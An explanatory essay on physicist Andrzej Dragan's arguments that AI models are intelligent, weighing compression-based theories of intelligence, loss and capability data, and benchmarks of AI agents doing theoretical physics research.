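# Andrzej Dragan on AI and the future of human work

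## Who Andrzej Dragan is and where he speaks about AI

Andrzej Dragan is a Polish theoretical physicist at the University of Warsaw who also works as a photographer and filmmaker. He has spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2024, and in October 2025 he published a book about it, *Quo vAIdis*. In it he asks whether machines that write, calculate and converse are really intelligent. The answer bears on how much intellectual work such machines could take over, meaning paid work whose product is mainly thought, such as research, programming, writing, design and teaching.

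### The physicist

Dragan earned his doctorate at the University of Warsaw and then his habilitation, a higher academic degree in Poland. Borek's *Pułapka na ludzi myślących*, a review of one of Dragan's earlier books, gives the subject of his habilitation as relativistic quantum information. Researchers in that field study what happens to quantum states, and the information they carry, when observers accelerate or gravity is very strong. Dragan has also worked at Imperial College London and the University of Nottingham, and MDWiki's *Andrzej Dragan* lists a visiting post at the National University of Singapore. By 2024 he had written about 60 scientific articles and led a research group on combining relativity with quantum theory, according to the Nicolaus Copernicus Superior School's biography, *Prof. Andrzej Dragan*.

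A lecture Dragan gave on 12 December 2022 at IPPT PAN, an institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, shows the kind of physics he works on. According to the institute's *Quantum theory vs black holes*, he covered the slow evaporation of black holes, how precisely quantum teleportation works in strong gravity, and the Unruh effect, in which an accelerating observer sees particles that do not exist for an observer moving steadily. In June 2026 he told users of Wykop, a Polish link-sharing and discussion site, that he and a student had just finished a paper on detecting quantum entanglement through the event horizon of a black hole. He said he was also teaching himself a piece of physics he had avoided until then, because a current project needed it.

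His most disputed papers concern observers who move faster than light. Textbook relativity leaves them out, although its equations allow them. In *Quantum principle of relativity* (2019), Dragan and Artur Ekert, a pioneer of quantum cryptography, included them and argued that two features of quantum theory then follow from relativity: events without a cause and particles that travel along several paths at once. Published criticisms include *Galilean invariance without superluminal particles* (2021) and Ryszard Horodecki's *Comment on 'Quantum principle of relativity'* (2023). Horodecki doubted that relativity alone could yield all of quantum theory. In their *Reply to the comment on "Quantum principle of relativity"* (2023), Dragan and Ekert granted that not every formal part of the theory follows.

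In *AMA Andrzej Dragan zapraszam do zadawania pytań*, a Wykop user asked Dragan whether anyone had yet shown this work to be worthless. Dragan replied that there were five papers in the series and that the first had drawn four or five critical comments. He wrote that none of the criticism had convinced him or his co-authors, and he called the discussion healthy for an unexpected proposal in physics. He therefore had some practice defending a minority position before he joined the debate about AI.

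### The photographer and filmmaker

Outside physics, Dragan became known for his portraits. He has photographed the director David Lynch (2005), the actors Mads Mikkelsen (2007) and Jim Broadbent (2010), the singer Joss Stone (2016), and many Polish public figures. Photographers call the look of these pictures the "Dragan effect". The pictures are dark and high in contrast, and digital processing brings out the lines and pores of the face. He won a Photographer of the Year competition run by the British magazine *Digital Camera*, and has exhibited in Milan, Paris, New York and Tokyo. He has also made short films, as well as music videos for the rapper Quebonafide, the metal band Behemoth and the pianist Hania Rani.

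Dragan made his living from photography for a time. When a Wykop user asked what he earned, he recalled his old joke that he had the best-paid job in the world, since 1/125 of a second of work could, with luck, pay for a good car. He added that budgets like that are gone for good. He did not give a reason or blame AI, but he has seen such budgets disappear from a creative trade he practised himself.

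Dragan started using computers early. At the end of the twentieth century he was active in the demoscene of the Amiga, a home computer that Commodore sold from 1985. The demoscene is a subculture of programmers, graphic artists and musicians who write short programs, or "demos", that generate animation and music as they run, often on machines that seem too weak for it. As a teenager he also won prizes in electronic music competitions. Demos combine code and art, and he has worked with both ever since.

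### Where he has spoken about AI

The first dated occasion is the 2024 Futurist of the Year congress, where Dragan was a speaker. The Nicolaus Copernicus Superior School, a Polish university, released an interview with him from the event, titled "Between Truth and Ignorance", on AI, education and theoretical physics. On 6 September 2025, he gave a forty-minute popular lecture at the national congress of Polish physicists in Katowice. The programme, Zjazd Fizyków Polskich's *Wykład popularnonaukowy (prof. Andrzej Dragan)* (2025), lists no topic for the lecture, so it cannot count as a talk on AI.

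*Quo vAIdis* came out the next month from Otwarte, a publisher in Kraków. The title is a pun on the Latin *quo vadis* ("where are you going?"), which Polish readers know from Henryk Sienkiewicz's novel. Dragan had already reached a popular audience with *Kwantechizm* (2019), his book on quantum physics, which Otwarte reissued in an expanded edition in 2022. The academic publisher World Scientific published his other earlier book, *Unusually Special Relativity*, in English.

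Dragan promoted the new book on television. The computer scientist Janusz Zalewski, who reviewed it for the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), watched one of these interviews just before he received the book, and strongly disliked it. In PTI's *Quo vAIdis* (2025), he describes Dragan making pretentious statements to an interviewer who asked questions "on his knees", and repeatedly holding the book's black, illegible cover up to the camera. Zalewski concluded that people who talk loudly, fast and with great confidence are not always right, but reading the book changed his mind about Dragan. He does not name the programme or give its date, though it must have aired before his review appeared in December 2025. His complaint is useful because much of what the Polish public knows of Dragan's views on AI comes from live conversation, where a guest has little time for qualifications and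 an admiring host may not ask for any.

The book also reached people outside physics and computing. The historians Ruchniewicz and Wiszewski put it on the reading list for their podcast episode about AI, along with a YouTube conversation about the book from the channel Plik Tekstowy. Their notes do not name the speakers in that conversation, so nothing said in it can safely be attributed to Dragan.

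He has also been a guest of the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit, a large conference and careers fair in Warsaw, where his first visit was about quantum mechanics and relativity. The summit's *Always the provocateur, prof. Dragan uncompromisingly tears down our illusions* announced his return, this time with AI as a main subject. The undated text mentions the book's publication and places his first visit two years earlier. It attributes several views to Dragan, including that people have built advanced AI without understanding how it works and that social media algorithms already understand human psychology better than people do. Because this is publicity copy that paraphrases him without quoting him, it is a fair guide to his themes but poor evidence of his exact claims.

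In early June 2026 Dragan opened an account on Wykop and invited its users to a question session on 24 June. He wrote that for some time he had been doing what he could to limit his presence in public life, but that he would gladly make an exception for them. More than 1,500 users upvoted the post. When someone in the session wished him further success in popularising science, he replied that he was counting on his colleagues for that, since he had already talked more than enough. His other answers in the first hour were about the faster-than-light papers, his income, his current research and an album of his old portraits that he had begun to put together, so they are a better source on his career than on AI.

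### What a large language model is

Dragan's book is mostly about large language models. These are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, after which they can answer questions, write and reason. A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

To train the network, a program cuts a vast body of text into short pieces, usually words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The network takes a stretch of this text, multiplies and adds the numbers through many layers of weights, and produces a probability for every piece that could come next. Given "Warsaw is the capital of", an untrained network spreads its probabilities almost evenly over tens of thousands of candidates. The training program compares this output with the word that followed, "Poland",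 calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly so that "Poland" becomes more probable next time. After trillions of corrections, the network assigns high probabilities to sensible continuations, even for texts that nobody has written before. To produce an answer, the computer picks one piece from the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next piece.

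A network at this stage only continues text. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further to make it helpful. PTI's *Życie ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2025) describes the familiar chatbot as a user interface to a large language model with two additions: supervised learning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to users' opinions of its output. More recent models also write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and many can run programs or search the web along the way.

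The basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A false continuation can be as probable as a true one if it sounds right, so language models sometimes invent facts, quotations and legal rulings and state them with complete assurance. *Epic Fails* (2026) compares them to a confabulator, a person who fills gaps in memory with whatever fits, without realizing it. In one of its cases, the company Exdrog had submitted the best offer in a tender for maintaining roads in Poland's Małopolska region, but the paperwork turned out to contain 280 pages of what the article calls tax fiction.

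The publicity for the Women in Tech Summit mentions the sceptics' view that such models are just "mathematical functions multiplying matrices to guess the next word". This describes the mechanics correctly, and in the book Dragan considers whether it also rules out intelligence.

### Tasks, jobs and employment

Predictions about AI and work often confuse three claims. The first is that AI can do a task, such as solving an equation, retouching a portrait or drafting a tender document. The second is that AI can do a whole job, including whatever connects its tasks. The third is that employers will stop hiring people for that job. *Replacement*, in the strict sense, requires all three to be true, because it means AI does a job so that employers no longer pay anyone to do it.

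The Exdrog case shows how a task differs from a job. A language model can draft 280 pages on tax faster than any accountant. But the job of preparing a bid also includes making sure that the tax rulings exist, noticing when an argument is too convenient, and answering to the client if it fails. An employer who sees that a model can write the document learns very little about whether it can do the rest. Similarly, a portrait photographer's job includes retouching, but also finding clients, lighting the sitter and getting a stranger to relax.

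An employer may keep a person in a job that AI could do, because the law requires a human signature or because customers prefer to deal with a person. An employer may also cut staff when AI does only part of the job, depending on demand. Suppose an office has ten translators and AI takes over half of each one's hours. If the office has the same amount of text to translate, five translators are enough, even though AI cannot do the whole job of any of them. If lower prices bring in twice as much text, all ten stay.

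Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Tests on well-defined problems can show that AI does a task. Showing that it does a job requires giving it the whole job, including the poorly defined parts, and checking the result after weeks or months. Claims about employment require figures on vacancies, wages and headcounts, which arrive late and depend on many things besides AI.

Dragan is better qualified to make some of these claims than others. He is a working physicist and artist who explains AI to the public, and he knows first-hand what it takes to write a physics paper or make a portrait. He speaks as an expert when he judges that a machine has done a piece of physics well. He has also led a research group and supervised students, so he can say a good deal about what else a physicist's job involves. His career in relativity and photography gives him no special knowledge of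 whether universities, studios and publishers will go on paying people, except that he saw the big budgets disappear in one market.

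## Why Dragan thinks machines can do intellectual work

Dragan's case depends on his view of intelligence, which he describes in *Quo vAIdis* as the ability to spot analogies and find short descriptions of data. He argues that trained neural networks have this ability. If he is right, the fact that work requires intelligence is not enough reason to think a machine can't do it.

### The argument of *Quo vAIdis*

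The first chapter describes a program Dragan wrote when he was young. In a passage Zalewski quotes in PTI's review of the book, Dragan recalls that the program "evolutionarily" learned a clever behaviour that had not occurred to him, its author. Evolutionary programs generate random variants of a strategy, score them, keep the best and vary those again. The programmer writes the scoring rule but not the strategies, so the program can produce a good strategy that the programmer would never have found. Dragan also points to chess engines, which, in the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's paraphrase, beat grandmasters even though their programmers may not know how to play.

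A program's ability to surpass its author does not establish much about intelligence, since a pocket calculator also beats its designers at arithmetic. Chess is also an unusually easy case because the rules determine who has won. A computer can play millions of games against itself and score every one, whereas nobody can score a million school curricula overnight. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess through such self-play in 2017, starting with only the rules.

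Dragan then describes ways of tricking ChatGPT and asks whether it only retrieves ready-made answers from its training data or can also solve problems that are not there. Drawing on experiments, he argues that the quality of language models depends heavily on recognising analogies. A physics student who understands water in pipes can work out a good deal about current in wires, because pressure has the same role in pipes as voltage has in wires. Similarly, a network that has stored the structure many cases share can handle a new case whose exact wording was never in its training data.

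An analogy of this kind also saves space, since one description covers two subjects. Dragan's other mark of intelligence is data compression, which means using patterns in data to describe it in fewer bits. His example is Copernicus, who used observations astronomers already had to describe the motion of the planets much more simply.

Copernicus kept the small auxiliary circles of the older astronomy, and his predictions were not clearly better than Ptolemy's. But Ptolemy had to build a copy of the Sun's yearly motion into his model of each planet, while Copernicus included it once, as the motion of the Earth. A good compression program likewise stores a repeated pattern once and refers back to it. Kepler's ellipses later removed most of the remaining complexity from the Copernican system.

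The second half of the book explains how neural networks work, from how training corrects their weights to the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Dragan uses this explanation to argue that the models of 2025 do far more than manipulate large data sets statistically.

Zalewski began the book in a bad mood, after the television interview in which Dragan, besides showing off, had proposed funding for his colleagues' research, but he softened within a few pages. In his column, which appeared under the heading "Required reading" in the society's magazine, Domena (2025), he writes that he had read a great many books on AI and found Dragan's explanations more precise than those in any of them. He ends by calling the book a real pearl. His one serious complaint is that Dragan gives no references. Zalewski would throw out any student who brought him a draft like that, whatever it contained.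 The omission matters most for the claim about analogies, because Dragan supports it with experiments, and without references readers cannot easily check the methods used. Zalewski recommends the book as a clear explanation, but he does not test that claim himself or confirm the book's theory of intelligence.

### Why prediction is compression

Language models learn by predicting text, and Dragan measures intelligence by compression. Information theory connects the two. If a model gives a symbol probability *p* and that symbol occurs, recording it takes −log₂ *p* bits, so the higher the probability, the fewer bits it takes.

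A list of 1,000 unpredictable yes/no symbols requires 1,000 bits, 1 for each symbol, because each value has probability 0.5. If each symbol instead independently takes its likelier value with probability 0.9, an expected symbol requires about 0.152 bits and a surprising one about 3.32. Roughly 900 expected symbols then take up 137 bits and 100 surprising ones take up 332, for a total of about 469.

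The description is shortest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so an overconfident model produces a longer one. A model that gave the likelier value a probability of 0.99 would use slightly fewer bits each time that value appeared but 6.64 bits each time the other did, and the whole list would take about 677 bits.

Software can turn these probabilities into a file with arithmetic coding. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol, keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to that symbol's probability. Any number in the remaining interval identifies the whole text. A second computer with the same model recalculates the fractions and recovers the text exactly. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that for long texts the file exceeds the theoretical minimum by only a couple of bits. He also points out that the loss, the number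 that training reduces, is the average number of bits per symbol. Developers usually compute it with natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

Greene tried this on three texts with the Qwen3 series of models. He chose two of them because they came out a year after the models did, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. One of these was a sample of English news from 2026. Plain text takes 8 bits per byte. The common compression program gzip reduced the news sample to 3.03 bits per byte, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.80 and the largest he tested to 0.60. The third text was *Finnegans Wake* (1939), which James Joyce wrote largely in a language of his own. Even the largest model needed 1.87 bits per byte for it. The models beat gzip by using the regularities of ordinary English and ordinary subjects, and they do much worse where Joyce broke those regularities.

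However, nobody can unpack such a file without the model, and the smallest Qwen3 model takes up 600 megabytes. The model's size has to be counted, because otherwise anyone could cheat by hiding the text in the decompression program. When Greene included it in the compressed size of one megabyte of news, the total rose to about 4,800 bits per byte. The model would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text before the total was smaller than with zstd, a more modern relative of gzip.

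### The Hutter Prize

According to the Summit's account of the book, the Hutter Prize is one source of Dragan's idea. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded it in 2006 to encourage research on AI, on the theory that compressing human knowledge very well requires something like understanding it. Since 2020, contestants have had to compress one gigabyte of text from the English Wikipedia so that a program can restore every character. The judges count the decompression program as part of the compressed size and limit running time and memory. Each improvement on the record earns a share of €500,000.

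Two small examples illustrate the theory behind the prize. A program that has learned the rule for English plurals does not need to store each plural. A program that has learned the typical order of events in a biography can give "died in" a high probability at the right place. Each regularity a program learns saves bits, whether it concerns spelling, grammar or the world.

Even so, the contest results make it hard to equate compression with intelligence. By September 2024 the record stood at about 111 megabytes, a ninth of the original size. The winning program combined the guesses of many small statistical predictors, and it could not hold a conversation or solve an equation. The large models that can do those things are far too big to enter. Part of the reason is that the prize requires programs to reproduce every character. A person who understands an encyclopedia article remembers its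 content but forgets most of its wording, while a contestant's program must store the wording too. A record is therefore good evidence that a program can find patterns in text, but people need only some of those patterns for work.

### The stochastic parrot

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the sceptics their slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had prepared the argument a year earlier with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other islander, attacked by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give a useful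 answer because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

On this view, Dragan's compression premise is not enough to establish understanding, because a model could compress sentences about bears very well without understanding what a bear is.

One reply comes from an experiment with the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to moves that were legal there. They trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made almost only legal moves in those games. At least in Othello, learning to predict moves produced a working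 model of the board, as Dragan's argument requires.

Othello has 64 squares and strict rules, so the result does not settle whether the same holds for bears. Training has also changed since the octopus story. Developers now let models write programs, run them and learn from whether they worked, which connects the text to something outside it. Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on what the word means. For work, it matters more whether a model can solve problems whose solutions are not in its training data. The AI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids in 2026 cannot have copied the answer.

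### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, accepts that machines can acquire great skill but denies that skill is intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what was built into it and how much experience it has had. With enough data, a developer can train a system to be skilled at almost any task. Language models train on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by the early teens. By Chollet's standard, a model that writes as well as a fifteen-year-old is much less intelligent than the teenager, because it needed far more text to learn.

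To measure this, Chollet made a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. Most people find them manageable. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5%, but in December 2024 a preview of its successor, o3, solved 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. Large models could evidently solve new puzzles once developers had trained them to reason at length, though o3's training had included Chollet's public examples and it used a lot of computation for each answer.

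Chollet's and Dragan's views are more alike than they seem. Greene describes a way to compress data without sending the model: two computers start with identical untrained networks and train them in step as the data arrive. The compressed file's length is the sum of the prediction errors made during training, so a network that learns from fewer examples produces a shorter file. This kind of compression favors fast learning, as Chollet wants, whereas a finished model's loss doesn't reflect how much text the model needed to reach it.

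Slow learning may matter less to an employer in a model than in a person, because a company pays to train the model once and can then run thousands of copies. It becomes a handicap in work where there is little to learn from, such as applying a new law or serving a client with unusual habits.

### Does better prediction bring greater ability?

A year after Dragan's book, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) described modern AI in terms very similar to his. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a huge body of data. He proposed that AI companies use their models' loss as a shared safety measure, and released OpenAI's own loss figures, which bear directly on Dragan's premise. Neither Pachocki nor the people who answered him were discussing Dragan.

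In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested the models on code from its own collection that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The cause of the jump is disputed. A LessWrong commenter argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied the delayed research all at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. Neither doubt affects Dragan's argument much, because his premise is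 about what happens to ability when loss falls, regardless of the cause.

The older models in the record are a problem for him on that point. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became vastly more useful. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued this in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The two models so far apart on Chollet's puzzles were therefore almost equally good at predicting text.

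Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for getting a task right. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound, but no upper bound, on what a model can do.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the two contributions. He predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights from their loss and release date. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, newer models still gained 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. Ivanov also explains why compression and ability can never be exactly the same. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite loss, because −log₂ 0 is infinite, but it could still do everything else very well.

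The acceleration of 2026 has not brought a proportional gain in capability either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while two broad measures of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Dragan's premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Learning to compress text gives a model the knowledge that everything later builds on, as Raschka (2026) also argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but much of the ability to do a job comes from practice with rewards. Such practice is easiest to arrange where a computer can check the result, as in programming or mathematics. The chess example has the same difficulty, since a machine can most easily overtake its makers where somebody can write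 down what counts as winning.

### From intelligence to jobs

Suppose Dragan is right about intelligence. Several things must still be true before anyone loses a job.

The machine has to be reliable over a whole piece of work. If a job takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all twenty right only about two times in three. A low average loss is weak evidence of this reliability, because the average gives every word the same weight. If a 280-page tender document cites a tax ruling that does not exist, the few words naming it hardly change the average, but they can ruin the bid.

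Checking must also take less time than doing the work. A lawyer who has to look up every precedent in a machine's draft may save no time. Even when checking is faster, the effect on staff depends on demand, as with the ten translators. None of this follows from a theory of intelligence, and the outcome can vary by trade.

Measuring work directly would help more than measuring loss. Kaplan wants AI companies to track how much AI speeds up their own research, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, plans to watch how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI in 2027. Both measurements would show machines doing intellectual work, but not whether anyone had stopped paying people to do it.

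Neither Zalewski's review nor the Summit's publicity attributes a forecast of job losses to Dragan. The publicity only asks whether AI will outpace the human intellect, and adds that he does not feed everyday fears. He may have made such a forecast elsewhere, but the argument described in these two short summaries is about what machines can do. A claim that he predicts mass unemployment would need another source, such as a specific interview.

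## Whether AI can replace physicists and other scientists

Dragan can judge a machine's work in physics as an expert, but his traceable remarks about AI and research are few and general. The Nicolaus Copernicus Superior School quotes one from an interview for its Futurist of the Year congress, held in Warsaw on 9–11 April 2024. He said that an atomic explosion grows exponentially, like a chain reaction, but that the development of neural networks is "like a chain reaction of chain reactions".

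In a nuclear chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split more nuclei, so the number of splits keeps doubling at equal intervals. If the growth rate itself grew in this way, each doubling would take less time than the last. Dragan did not say which quantity he had in mind, over what period, or what this growth would mean for physicists, so his remark is too vague to test. It does convey how fast he thought AI was moving in 2024.

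In October 2025, Dragan claimed in *Quo vAIdis* that language models could already use analogies to solve problems they had never seen. This claim is easier to test, because much of a physicist's work consists of such problems. PTI's review, the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's publicity and his first hour of answers on Wykop give no date or probability for machines taking over science.

### The parts of a theorist's work

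In June 2026, Dragan was teaching himself new physics for a project that he and others had already been working on for several months. In a project like that, someone has to choose a question, turn it into something that can be calculated, do the calculation, check it, and judge whether the result matters and whether an experiment could test it.

A dispute in physics may depend little on calculation, as with the one over Dragan's papers on faster-than-light observers. Horodecki doubted the conclusions Dragan and Ekert drew from the equations, so a machine that never made an algebraic mistake would not have settled the argument.

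*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly. Theorists construct theories of the physical world, ask good questions of them, and turn those questions into concrete calculations. The easiest part to test, a calculation with a checkable answer, therefore comes only late in the process.

### Calculation

For their test, Chandra and colleagues asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of in their own areas, with answers that were unpublished, easy to verify and practically impossible to guess. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow and biological physics to particle physics and black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. None was an important open problem. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which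 can be solved by using known techniques to extend a known result.

One of the problems is close to Dragan's interests. The task is to find the Page time of a black string, which is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. The Page time is the moment when the black string's entanglement with the radiation it gives off stops growing. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. To solve the new one, a physicist would have to find that paper, rewrite its equations for four dimensions, and solve them on a computer, taking care near the points where they break down. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day. Before modern AI agents, the few other experts who could solve it would have needed several days.

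Each agent, a language model with software that lets it use tools, worked without human hints. It could write and run programs, and it attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Correct with web search, of 50 | Correct without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
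| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list prices |

These results support Dragan's claim about analogy. Many contributors had created their problem by altering a calculation from a recent paper so that the old answer would not help find the new one. On the black string problem, Gemini and GLM found the old paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, roughly as the parrot theory predicts, while Astra adapted them correctly.

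Memory also helped the models. Most scores hardly changed when the models lost access to the web, even though some problems used notation that a human could not understand without the background paper. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A good theorist also knows many papers, but nobody knows the papers in every area the test covers.

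The sample is small, and each agent attempted each version of the test only once. Astra's score of 49 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked to the companies. Neither caveat changes the broad result, which is that a calculation that used to take an expert a day now costs a few dollars.

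A larger result came on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory. This theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had calculated with it for decades, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions. The AI proved this for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. However, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

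The proof solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle cannot have an arbitrarily small mass. The AI therefore went far beyond routine problem-solving, but people had chosen the question and stated it precisely in 2000. The dispute over credit also matters for whether AI can replace scientists, because if the proof depended heavily on earlier human ideas, it is weaker evidence that a machine could have managed without the people who had them.

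### Checking

At first, Chandra and colleagues thought Astra had failed several more problems. When they checked with the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and the corrected answers all agreed with Astra's. A physicist whose calculation disagrees with a machine's can therefore no longer assume that the machine is wrong.

Other physics tests have had the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded the models' answers and found that some evaluations were broken and that the best models had little room left to improve on some leading tests. Some of the low physics scores that sceptics cite may therefore come from faulty answer keys.

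But Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, which can be correct even when the argument behind them is wrong. *PHYRD* (2026) examines the reasoning more closely. It includes 63 problems that require a model to derive a published result and 43 that require it to work out what happens when the theoretical conditions change. The models' remaining failures included missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and ordinary algebra errors. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports similarly mixed results on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics.

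Models can also wrongly reject a problem as impossible to solve, as Astra did with two problems when it had no web search. A physicist who trusted that answer would have dropped a good project and would have had no calculation to check.

In pure mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can take over much of this work, because it verifies every logical step. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Physics also requires checking whether the assumptions describe nature, which no proof checker can do.

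### Choosing what to work on

According to Chandra and colleagues, autonomous agents were skilled at solving problems but had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. The team suggests two reasons from its own experience. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is just as interesting, but agents are bad at changing direction like this. Agents also seem to lack physicists' taste in problems. When the team asked for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find dull.

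Chandra and colleagues could not quantify either impression, and they acknowledge that other physicists may have had different experiences. The one problem that no model solved weakly supports these impressions. The solver is given a curve and must find an equation that would produce it, which requires interpreting the terms of the question a little loosely, as a researcher sometimes must with imprecise data. This is closer to finding a law than to applying one, but it is a single example, and Chandra and colleagues themselves describe the solution as involving some play on words.

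Two studies of AI research, rather than physics, come closer to measuring these skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The human researchers then judged the results and rejected both. Two projects are a very small sample, but a claim about a job requires evidence from whole projects like these.

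In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them separately from running them. Claude Opus 5.5 did the design and interpretation on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as even the best attempt on each task by the 24 human experts the researchers recruited. The researchers also found that models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

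The two results are compatible, because a model may be very good at picking the next experiment and still fail at a project that requires hundreds of decisions, including when to stop. The dates also matter, since Kirgis and colleagues published in July, before Opus 5.5 came out. TasteVal weakens the idea that only humans have taste, because choosing a worthwhile experiment takes a good deal of it. However, the researchers had already set the tasks, and in AI research an experiment can return a clear answer within hours, whereas a theorist who picks a bad question may not find out for ten years.

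Taste is also partly a matter of fashion. Many physicists would have advised Dragan against spending years on faster-than-light observers, and a model that had learned the profession's average taste might have done the same. Whether that advice would have been good depends on whether the idea is right. Physicists do not agree on that, so nobody can yet use a case like this to train or grade a model.

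### The need for experiments

On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist affiliated with Stanford who also works for OpenAI, published a preprint on quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. He used GPT-6 Astra and claims considerable progress. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* (2026), the work took 400 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That is more than ten times as many as Astra used, with web search, on all 50 of Chandra and colleagues' problems. The newspaper reports that scientists are sceptical so far.

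A week later, Nauka w Polsce's *Sztuczna inteligencja na tropie kwantowej grawitacji* (2026) used an AI-assisted model of quantum gravity to explain how physics differs from mathematics. Once Pythagoras' theorem is proved, nobody needs to measure more triangles, but a physical theory can pass thousands of experiments without becoming certain. One reliable contradictory result is enough to overturn it or limit where it applies. A fundamental discovery in physics therefore requires more than flawless reasoning.

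Quantum gravity is an extreme case. Its effects should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Physicists already have more candidate theories than they can test, so a machine that wrote a new one every day would mainly add to the untested ones. It would help much more by finding a prediction that an affordable experiment could check.

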